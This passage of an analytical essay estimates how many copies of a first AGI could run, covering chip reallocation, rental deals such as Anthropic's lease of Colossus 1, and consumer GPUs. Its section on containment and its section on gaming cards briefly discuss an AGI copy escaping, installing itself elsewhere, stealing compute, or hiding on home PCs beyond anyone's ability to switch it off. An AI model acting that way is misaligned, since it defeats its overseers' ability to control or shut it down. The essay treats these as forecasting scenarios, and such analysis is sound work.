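3. **Loading the weights.** At DeepSeek's peak rate of about 43 gigabytes per second for each machine, a 500-gigabyte model loads in 12 seconds. If 3,000 machines all fetched a full copy at once, the shared storage would be the bottleneck, and loading would take three to four minutes. Starting the inference program and testing it adds a few more.
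4. **Routing requests.** The software that distributes work adds the new machines to its list, which takes seconds.

Switching the chips from training to running copies should take no more than an hour. It could take much longer if the inference program were new. SemiAnalysis recorded that after DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, engineers made it run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips in the first 26 days. A developer running its own model on its own chips is unlikely to face that delay, because it will have needed a fast inference program during training.

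### Companies that already move chips back and forth

DeepSeek moves chips between inference and training every day. It reports using all its inference machines during the busy daytime hours and lending some of them to research and training at night. The service used 278 machines at its peak, slightly more than DeepSeek had used to train V3. Average use was 227 machines, and the gap between that and the peak comes to about 1,200 machine-hours a day, or nearly 10,000 chip-hours. These moves show that the mechanics are routine, but they are between research and a mature service, so they are little evidence of what would happen on the first day of a new model.

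OpenAI shifted its chips in a less orderly way in March 2025, when its new image generator went viral. The company gained a million users in under an hour, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had to borrow computing power from research and slow the release of new features, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI's GPU supply*. Its president, Greg Brockman, later called this "sacrificing the future for the present", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Neither said how many chips were moved, but there were too few to meet demand, so OpenAI also had to limit how many images people could make.

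How much a company could gain by moving all its training chips to running copies depends on how it divides its chips now. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate is based on documents shown to investors before the year was over, and it leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of the inference share range from about 40% to half. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and roughly $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

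| Company and period | Share of compute for inference | Gain if all of it ran copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (Epoch AI) | 26% | 3.8-fold |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch AI, Epoch AI) | 40–50% | 2- to 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Downing) | under 33% | over 3-fold |

The last column assumes that a dollar buys about the same computing power for research as for inference. At the end of 2025, switching the research half of OpenAI's chips to inference would have added about 4 million instances. That is several times the number the 90-day example gives for a single training run, because most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final run. An AGI developer could also use all of those chips.

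### Part of the fleet is running copies already

The switch from training a model to running copies of it is less abrupt for current models than it was for older ones. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The model attempts these tasks by generating text, which is inference, so the cluster is already running the model during training.

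Each token takes 2P operations to write and about 6P to learn from. If writing uses the chips a fifth as efficiently as learning does, it takes as long as 10P operations of learning would, so the cluster spends 10/16 of its time running copies. Stopping the learning and using every chip for writing would then raise output only 1.6-fold, compared with fourfold if the two stages were equally efficient. Real systems also discard some attempts without learning from them, which makes the gain smaller still.

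Dean estimates that post-training, mostly reinforcement learning in his forecast, took half of the leading company's training compute in 2025 and will take 95% by late 2027. About another fifth of all the company's compute goes to generating synthetic text to learn from. If these estimates are right, a company about to finish an AGI will already be running a great many copies of something close to it. Those copies will be solving practice problems, and their answers will mostly go to waste. Moving them to real tasks would be a large and sudden change for everyone else, but it would change the number of copies running much less.

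### What else the company wants the chips for

A company that finishes an AGI will still need its research chips, because it will want to test new ideas and its competitors will be training their next models. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Another 20% goes to training, 22% to synthetic data and 13% to serving customers. He keeps the researchers' share low because extra researchers would have nothing to do if running them used up the compute for their experiments.

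Dean says these percentages are guesses, and OpenAI gave customers a larger share in 2025 than the 30% he had assumed. His reasoning is stronger than the numbers, because an AGI that designs a new training method still has to test it on the same chips that run the AGI. How much this reduces the number of copies depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, which nobody knows. If customers would pay a great deal for AGI labour, the company also has a strong reason to sell it instead of using the chips for research.

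In the discussion under devrandom's post, one commenter described a central group of a few thousand GPUs that keeps learning from the hardest cases the copies send back, and sends small updates to all of them. Keeping the copies up to date this way would take far less computation than training the model from scratch.

The companies' current behaviour suggests they will keep a lot of compute for research even when they can't meet customer demand. In 2026 Anthropic was so short of capacity that it counted peak-hour use more heavily against subscribers' limits (Alderson 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Over the same half-year, most of its compute spending went on R&D. It met part of the shortage by renting chips from a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI.

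## Getting chips from other owners

Even if a developer ran copies on every chip it had, it would be using only a small part of the world's stock. OpenAI probably had more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, and its share was about 11% of the AI chips then running. In the formula for the number of instances, f would therefore start at about 0.1. For the larger forecasts to come true, f would have to rise towards 1, so the AGI's developer would have to get chips that other companies are already using.

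### Who has the chips now

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five best-supplied frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100e running worldwide.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
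| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. The share would be about half if only 12 million were running, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably lower. The other chips probably serve smaller LLM companies, open models, image and sound generation, biology, robotics, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

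Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, gave newer figures in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He said OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with less than 4 gigawatts of data-centre power between them and would end it with more than 10, taking about 30% of the compute added that year. Their combined share of running chips would rise from 18% to about a quarter. He expects them to take 40–50% of the compute added in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, unless regulation slows them. If he is right, an AGI that arrived later would need fewer chips from other companies.

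According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each already rent chips to at least one of them. Ownership is therefore more concentrated than in an influential view described in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, in which AGI could run almost immediately on chips spread all over the world and controlled by a great many owners.

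### The outbidding argument

Byrnes made the case for a rapid transfer in a discussion with Stewart Hunter and Taylor, whose population estimates assume that an AGI runs only on as much compute as its developer used to train it. He thinks that most of the world's chips would soon be running AGIs, for these reasons:

1. An AGI can do any job that a skilled person can do remotely, including founding a company.
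2. Its operator can therefore earn more from an hour of chip time than any other customer can.
3. Cloud companies rent their chips to whoever pays most.
4. The operator spends its revenue on more chips, which bring in more revenue, until it has rented everything on the market.
5. If two companies have AGI, they bid against each other, and the chips run AGIs whichever of them wins.

The fifth step answers Stewart Hunter and Taylor's objection that competition would keep an AGI company from getting much compute. Competition between two AGI companies affects who makes the profit, but not what the chips are used for.

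At the 2025 rate for GPT-5, one H100e runs nearly five instances at human speed. If each instance's work is worth $50 an hour, the chip produces about $240 of work an hour. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual rentals, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An AGI company could pay almost ninety times that rental price before the rent exceeded the value of the work.

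The argument can hold even with a much lower estimate. At the bottom of the 90% interval for GPT-5, an hour on an H100e produces about $14 of work, still five times the rent. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, guessed that a gigawatt could support a million white-collar workers earning $100,000 each, which also comes to about $14 for each hour on an H100e. But if the first AGI needs a hundred times as much computation as GPT-5, as Ord's argument about expensive early systems suggests it might, that hour would produce only about $2.40 of work. The operator could then afford the October price only for work worth more than about $56 an hour, so the AGI would be limited to well-paid jobs until it became cheaper to run.

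The bid also falls as more AGIs compete for the same work. Suppose 500 million people do jobs an AGI could do remotely, and customers keep spending the same total amount on those jobs. AGIs on all 40 million H100e of late 2026 would add about 580 million worker-equivalents. The price of an hour's work would fall from $50 to about $23, and the value of an hour on a chip from $240 to about $110. Even if doubling the supply of work cut its price to a quarter, a chip-hour would be worth about $50. With constant total spending, the value of a chip-hour would fall to $2.74 only when AGIs were running on about 3 billion H100e, some 75 times the late-2026 stock, so the company would still have profitable work after renting every available chip.

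A mild form of this bidding is already happening. Patel says that renting compute usually costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. With the mix of chips in a 2024–25 data centre, $50 million is about $7 per H100e-hour. Although OpenAI and Anthropic can pay several times the market price, together they are on course to raise their share of the world's running chips by only about seven percentage points in 2026. An AGI company might be able to pay far more, but it would face many of the same delays.

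### Colossus 1

One large transfer between competitors took only weeks. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee, and used it for its Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 276,000 H100s, from about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer B200s. Construction began in April 2024 and the site reached that capacity in July 2025, at a cost of about $12.9 billion.

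On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent all of Colossus 1, with access to over 220,000 GPUs "within the month". Musk wrote at the time that he was willing to lease it after spending much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, so the final decision seems to have been quick. Epoch AI assumes, without direct observation, that Anthropic began using the chips on 1 June. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it brought the capacity into service. The transfer therefore took roughly four to eight weeks, whereas building the site took fifteen months. At the 2025 rate for GPT-5, Colossus 1 could run about 1.3 million instances.

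Very little had to change for the deal. The chips stayed in the same building and still belonged to SpaceX. Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs, as well as Amazon and Google chips, so it did not have to rewrite its software for an unfamiliar type of chip. Musk said that xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. The night before the announcement, xAI gave customers about two weeks' notice that it would shut down several Grok models. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison asked whether those models had been running at Colossus 1, but the connection is only a guess.

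SpaceX may have been willing to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic because the site worked poorly for training. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had delays when it connected Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also blames the mixture of chips, and reports that Anthropic uses the site for inference instead of training.

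Mixing different types of chips is a much smaller problem for inference than for training. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. Separate copies of a finished model don't wait for each other, and each group of copies can run on a small set of identical chips. An AGI company could therefore make good use of clusters that their owners find disappointing for training.

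Two weeks after the announcement, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two companies' filings and puts the number of GPUs at about 325,000, or about $5.27 per GPU-hour. The Colossus 2 chips are all Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. Adjusted for that, the price is roughly $3.30 per H100e-hour, about a fifth above the October rental price of an H100. The premium looks larger per unit of power. Patel puts the price at $25 million per megawatt a year, around twice the usual rate.

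The lease had a long term, but either company could end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short commitment. By October the companies had expanded the arrangement, and Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The earliest either side can give notice is January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

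Google has also rented compute from SpaceX, at $40 million per megawatt per year by Patel's account. He names Meta as the other company that could rent out compute as SpaceX did. Both build data centres with their own money before they have a customer, and can decide later whether to use the chips themselves or rent them to a competitor.

### Contracts, competitors and cash

Most owners are not in that position. Patel explains that a typical cloud company signs up a customer before it builds anything, because lenders want to see that commitment. So when AGI arrives, other customers will already have contracts for most of the chips. Stewart Hunter and Taylor cite such contracts as a reason to expect a delay, and Byrnes accepts that there could be one.

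How long contracts would delay a transfer depends on their terms. If every contract ran for three years with no early exit and the end dates were evenly spread, about 8% of the chips would become available each quarter. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically run for three years and let either party leave on 90 days' notice. On those terms, an owner could replace a customer within a few months, once any initial fixed period had ended. Customers might also give up their chips voluntarily. If its contract allows, a company that rents a chip for $2.74 an hour has a strong reason to pass it on to someone who can earn even $14 an hour from it. Contracts would probably delay the transfer for months, or for a few years in the least flexible cases.

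Stewart Hunter and Taylor also expect AI companies to withhold chips from each other. The Colossus lease and Google's cloud business are evidence against this. Google rents chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta while developing its own models. But these companies are renting to competitors they still hope to beat. A company that expected someone else's AGI to destroy its business might refuse to rent at any price. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, so if neither would rent to the AGI's developer, f could not rise much above two-thirds.

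Those companies might refuse only until they had AGIs of their own, which Byrnes would count as part of the same population. Stewart Hunter and Taylor agree that other developers might catch up, but they expect only a few companies to be near the frontier, so they think this would increase the population only modestly.

Owners may also attach conditions to the chips they rent out. Musk said SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, which makes the supply less secure for Anthropic.

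If customers were slow to adopt AGI, a company could put off bidding for other owners' chips. AGIs running on all of OpenAI's late-2025 chips could have done the work of about 25 million people, equal to nearly a fifth of the full-time US workforce. OpenAI would have had to find customers for most of that work before it needed anyone else's chips. It could have found them sooner by charging much less than $50 an hour, but each chip would then have earned less, and the company couldn't have bid as much for more chips.

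One commenter made a similar point to Byrnes, arguing that an AGI company can earn only as fast as its customers decide to buy. In its first round of renting, the company would therefore still be competing with ordinary chip renters and would win only a small fraction of the chips. The commenter added that even this could greatly increase the AGI population.

Recent revenue growth gives some idea of how long the early stage could last. Renting all 40 million H100e for a year at the October price would cost about $960 billion. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion, growing 7.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. At that rate, their combined revenue would reach $960 billion in about thirteen months. At the pace of Anthropic's best quarter, when its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion,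 this would take about six months.

These times underestimate the wait for companies that rely on revenue alone, because those companies have other costs and would drive up rents by bidding for more chips. If rents doubled, the wait would be two to four months longer. But companies also raise money from investors. Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX exceeds the two AI companies' combined annual revenue, so a shortage of cash in the first months need not prevent very large deals. Byrnes also sees limited money as a problem only at the start.

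### When the model has to stay on its owner's machines

A government that built an AGI might run it only on its own secure machines, and a company might do the same for fear of theft or loss of control. Stewart Hunter and Taylor see this as another reason to count only the developer's compute. Byrnes agrees this could happen, but expects the containment to last only a few months. It would end if someone stole or leaked the weights, if a copy escaped and began installing itself elsewhere, or if another company worked out how to build the same thing.

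Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that an AGI barely at human level would be less likely to escape than a far more capable one, and that a government pause might stop the developer's competitors too. They also listed several reasons why AI might stay near human level for years, including unexpected technical limits and a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips. Byrnes objected that most of these would stop AI from improving without stopping an existing AGI from spreading. A war that closed the chip factories, for example, would leave the existing chips available to run copies. He conceded that safety commitments might hold back the more careful companies, but thought this would give the less careful ones only a few months to catch up.

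A developer can keep control of a model while running it on rented machines, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Anthropic says it chooses locations in democratic countries with suitable laws and a secure supply chain. A rule like that might exclude China, but Chinese companies own only a little over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If rented data centres in the United States are secure enough for an AGI, its developer can still choose from most of the world's chips.

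A decision not to release the AGI would be a larger obstacle. Patel pointed out in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, and that a company which can't sell its best model earns less per megawatt and loses its advantage in bidding for chips. The developer of an unreleased AGI would have to rent chips with investors' money and whatever its older models earned. It might still profit indirectly by using the AGI for its own research. But the cycle in Byrnes's fourth step, in which sales pay for more chips, would not begin until the developer or a competitor released an AGI, which could take much longer than waiting for a contract to expire.

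US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, would have little effect on an American company's AGI population, because few of the chips are in China. They would matter much more if a Chinese company built the first AGI. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100–200 megawatts each, compared with more than 5 gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2026. A Chinese company would therefore start with a very small f, and American companies own most of the chips it would want to rent.

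Governments may also be able to override the market. The US Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 and must renew periodically, gave the president power to put defence orders ahead of a company's other contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities. If a government used such a power to run an AGI, existing contracts would not be much of an obstacle, and it could get chips faster than through an auction. It could also use the power to reserve chips for purposes other than the AGI.

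### What the chips would stop doing

Very little hardware sat idle in 2026, contrary to the assumption behind the early overhang arguments. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% from the start of that year to May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX told US regulators that the shortage would make it easy to find other customers if its agreements with Anthropic ended.

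An AGI would therefore displace work that the chips were already doing. The chips could still run the same number of instances, but the economy would gain less than that number suggests. Rents give a rough idea of how much less. The first customers to give up their chips will be those for whom an hour of chip time is worth little more than the market price, about $2.74. Later the AGI company would have to displace more valuable work, such as current LLM services that earn around $7 an hour. The displaced work would be worth between 1% and 3% as much as the AGI's work if an hour of AGI work on the same chip is worth $240, but between a fifth and a half as much if that hour is worth only $14.

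Some chips would be much harder to get than these averages suggest. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its AI compute in mid-2025 for recommender systems, which support its main business of selling ads. Meta would want compensation for lost advertising revenue as well as for the chips.

The change would be smallest at the AI companies. Their chips already run the best available models, so switching to AGI would add only the work that those models couldn't do or did badly. The winners of the bidding might also keep many of their new chips for research. Patel expects the leading developers to give customers a shrinking share of their compute, even as serving customers becomes more profitable, because the developers expect to gain more from building the next model.

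## Chips outside AI data centres

Byrnes's guess at the first AGI population would cover all the computing power in the world, including home PCs as well as the chips in AI data centres. Most of the world's billions of PCs, phones and games consoles are slow, so together they add much less computing power than you might expect from their number.

### Counting the devices

Graphics cards for desktop PCs are the easiest to count. Makers shipped 49 million in 2021 (Tom's Hardware, *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*) and 44 million in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share*, 2026). If makers ship about 40 million a year and each card lasts five years, roughly 200 million are in use. Peddie forecasts that 193 million will be in use in 2030 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, 2026).

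Most PCs have only a weaker GPU built into the main processor. Peddie (2026), in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, expects 3 billion PC GPUs of all kinds to be in use by 2029. That looks high, because shipping that many at the current rate of 70 million a quarter would take more than ten years. The table uses 2 billion. Its typical speeds and its numbers of phones, consoles and servers are rough guesses.

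| Devices | Number in use | Typical peak speed, FLOP/s | Typical memory | Total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 200 million | 1.5 × 10^13 | 8–12 GB | 3 million |
| PCs with built-in graphics | 2 billion | 10^12 | 8–16 GB | 2 million |
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 5 × 10^11 | 4–8 GB | 2.5 million |
| Games consoles | 100 million | 10^13 | 16 GB | 1 million |
| Ordinary servers | 70 million | 4 × 10^12 | over 100 GB | 0.3 million |

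The total is about 9 million H100e, a little over half of what AI data centres were running at the end of 2025 and less than a quarter of the 40 million at the end of 2026. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Many recent gaming cards and phones have extra circuits for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and counting those might raise the total to 30 million. But phones and thin laptops overheat if they run at full speed for long, so the usable total could be lower.

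Two other estimates give some support to the table. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) multiplied yearly sales by computing speed per dollar and got about 4 million H100e for all GPUs, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 million. Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, has estimated that all Fortnite players' PCs and consoles together use up to 30 gigawatts, according to Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*. At 300 watts each, that would be 100 million machines. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about as much power, but AI chips do several times more arithmetic per watt.

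Consumer machines mattered more when Byrnes first published his hardware estimates, in January 2023, because most GPU computing power was then in homes and offices. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so it must have been well under a million H100e at that time. Sales of gaming cards, by contrast, have hardly changed since then.

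Gaming cards compare better on memory bandwidth. If a typical card can fetch 300 gigabytes per second, 200 million of them can fetch about as much as all the AI chips running at the end of 2025. An algorithm that did little arithmetic on each number it fetched could therefore get far more from gaming cards than the table implies, provided it fitted in a card's 8–12 gigabytes of memory.

These chips would not bring the number of AGIs much closer to tens of billions. At the 2025 rate for GPT-5, 9 million H100e would run about 44 million instances, and 30 million H100e would run about 150 million.

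### What fits on one card

A card runs a model quickly only if the weights and the key-value cache fit in its own memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs a little under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes. If engineers compress each weight to half a byte, a model with 40 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes and leaves some room for the cache. At the same compression, Kimi K2.6's trillion weights alone would need sixteen of these cards.

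Epoch AI compared models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any size, using data up to August 2025. The small models performed as well as the best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on a set of very hard science questions in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Small models may lag further behind in real work, because developers are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

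More recent evidence also points to a longer lag. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. But the largest open-weight models don't fit on a gaming card. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match one of these, GLM 5.2, in about 18 months, a forecast he called conservative. Adding the two delays gives a lag of nearly two years.

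If the first AGI is an LLM, a version that can run on gaming cards will probably follow six months to two years later. Someone would also have to release or leak that version's weights.

Byrnes expects AGI to use a different algorithm that needs much less hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, the best card of early 2023, could run an AGI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His guess was for AGI three years after the method becomes widely known, or sooner if AGIs help to improve it, and the first AGI could need much more.

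The RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to Byrnes's figure for the brain, and has 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes based his estimate of the memory an AGI needs on GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and would still contain a hundred times more of the kind of knowledge LLMs have than any person does. A person's knowledge of that kind would therefore take up about one gigabyte. He supposed that about a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes.

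One commenter instead allowed one byte per connection between neurons and got 68 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much. Byrnes thinks the brain needs so many connections because each one does calculations as well as storing information. For instance, each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately how to detect edges, whereas a program can store the method once and use it everywhere.

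In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75% guess, saying he had already allowed for errors of that size. But 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card, so the guess now depends on the true figure being well below his limit.

### Splitting a model between houses

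A model too big for one card would run very slowly if cards in several houses shared the work on each layer, as chips in a data centre rack usually do. The chips have to exchange results before starting the next layer, and each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can send about 900 gigabytes per second to its neighbours. Suppose a home connection uploads 20 megabits per second, which is about 360,000 times slower, and a message takes 30 milliseconds to reach another house. A model like Kimi K2.6 has about 60 layers, so with two exchanges per layer, the message delays alone would add up to about 3.6 seconds per token.

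Giving each house a few complete layers would be better. Each house would then receive a token's intermediate result, run its layers and pass the new result to the next house. The result is only about 14 kilobytes for a model of this kind, which takes 6 milliseconds to upload. A chain of 20 houses would need about 0.7 seconds per token (20 × 36 milliseconds), so each instance would write 1.4 tokens per second, a sixth of the speed of human thought.

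The chain could work on many instances at once, which would make up for some of the slowness. Long inputs would be a bigger problem, because the intermediate results for 8,000 tokens come to more than 100 megabytes, and each house would need about 45 seconds to send them. If one owner switched off their PC, the chain would stop until another machine had downloaded the missing layers. These come to about 25 gigabytes, which would take about half an hour to download at 100 megabits per second.

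### Volunteers and miners

Even an AGI that fits on one card needs the owner's permission to use it, unless it steals the computing time. One large group of owners has lent out their machines for charity, and another has rented theirs out.

Since 2000, Folding@home has asked volunteers to run small pieces of protein simulation on their own computers. About 30,000 devices were taking part at the start of 2020. When the project turned to the virus that causes COVID-19, over 400,000 more joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of devices passed a million in less than three months.

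At its peak, Folding@home used about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. Zimmerman and colleagues conservatively estimated their combined speed at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, five times the peak of the fastest conventional supercomputer of the time. The project announced 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in April 2020, according to HotHardware's *Folding@home Tops World's Fastest Supercomputer With 2.4 ExaFLOPS For COVID-19 Research*. These two figures equal only 1,000 to 2,400 H100e, less than 1% of Colossus 1. If there were also about 200 million desktop graphics cards at that time, roughly one in 700 took part.

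Protein simulation suited home computers unusually well because each piece of work ran by itself for tens of minutes to a few days, and the computer contacted the project's servers only at the start and end. An AGI running on a single card could work in much the same way, but a model spread over 20 houses could not.

Payment attracted far more machines. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid "miners", whose computers competed to add the next batch of transactions to its records by guessing a number. Most miners used graphics cards (GPUs). An RTX 3090, one of the fastest, could earn about $2.80 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022). The article estimates that some 20 million GPUs were mining when the payments stopped, about 14 million of which miners had bought between late 2020 and early 2022.

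Electricity use suggests a similar number. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) estimates that the network's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts in May 2022 and that a typical card drew 109 watts. Subtracting the paper's allowance for cooling, other parts and losses leaves about 2.5 gigawatts for the cards themselves, enough to run 23 million. Mining power had fallen by almost a fifth by September, which leaves about 18 million cards. At the typical speed in the table above, 20 million cards equal 300,000 H100e, about as much as Colossus 1.

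On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so none of these cards could mine it any longer. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, estimated where the mining power went by converting the mining rates of other cryptocurrencies into Ethereum's. At least 41% of it moved to other currencies almost immediately. More than five months later 12% was still there, although a given amount of computation earned only about an eighth as much as before. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) reported an estimate that 20–30% of miners had shut down by the evening of the switch. An RTX 3090 could then earn about $0.65 a day on the mining service that Tom's Hardware tested, less than the $0.80 it cost in electricity.

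Owners seem to have moved far fewer cards to AI. In Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023), the broker Bitpro Consulting estimated that owners could repurpose 5–15% of cryptocurrency GPUs for AI and related work, which would be 1 to 3 million cards out of 20 million. The moves that companies announced were much smaller. Hive, a mining company, had used about 38,000 cards for Ethereum, or 0.2% of the 20 million, and turned to AI while keeping some for other currencies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI*. Hut 8, another miner, made $16.9 million in 2022 from renting out computing power, partly to AI customers. Kiffer and colleagues note that both companies reported heavy losses.

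When Ethereum stopped mining, miners could switch to another currency just by running a different program. AI customers, however, wanted high-end chips and technical support, and few miners had either. According to McDonald, most of the mining power came from machines with about six cards each, which is too few for a large model. The episode is weak evidence about what would happen after AGI, because ChatGPT had not yet come out and no model that ran on a gaming card could do $50 of work in an hour.

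### One card or a whole rack

If Byrnes is right that one AGI fits on an RTX 4090, and one desktop card in twenty is now at least that fast, people own enough of these cards to run 10 million AGIs. Electricity would not be an obstacle. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gaming PC that draws 400 watts costs about a dollar a day to run, and an AGI whose work was worth $50 an hour would earn that in just over a minute.

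Not every owner of a fast card would let it run AGIs. One desktop card in ten mined Ethereum, and the same share of the 10 million fast cards would run a million AGIs. The share that joined Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, would run about 14,000. Even all 10 million fast cards would add only 2.5% to the 400 million AGIs that the AI data centres of late 2026 could run with the same algorithm. Slower cards with enough memory could run the AGI at less than a fifth of the speed.

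Byrnes cares about gaming PCs mainly because, if one can run an AGI, anybody could do so at home, and he thinks only something as extreme as totalitarian surveillance could prevent it. A few thousand hidden AGIs might matter more than millions in a data centre, because nobody could find them to switch them off.

If an AGI needs a rack of linked chips, the chips in homes would contribute almost nothing. Even the kind of AGI Byrnes expects might need a rack. A commenter on his post argued that a brain-like program would have to fetch about a byte from memory for every operation, so one AGI would need the memory bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s. In January 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is the peak speed of about 3,600 such cards. Byrnes considers that at least 3,000 times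 too high, and he notes that the forecasters had a less capable AGI in mind.

Somebody could buy up gaming cards and put them in one building, where network cables would cut the delay between machines to well under a millisecond. Holding Kimi K2.6 would take about 60 cards with 8 gigabytes each, and the buyer would need space, power and cooling for them, much as for a new data centre. Ordinary servers already have space, power and cooling, as well as plenty of memory, and cloud companies rent out many of them by the hour. But they do arithmetic so slowly that all 70 million of these servers together would add only about as much computing power as one more Colossus 1.

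## What existing chips can and cannot run well

Based on Byrnes's figure for the brain, the AI chips of late 2025 could run 160 million AGIs, but only if they ran the AGI's algorithm at peak speed, with an efficiency loss (L) of 1. A new algorithm might have a much larger loss.

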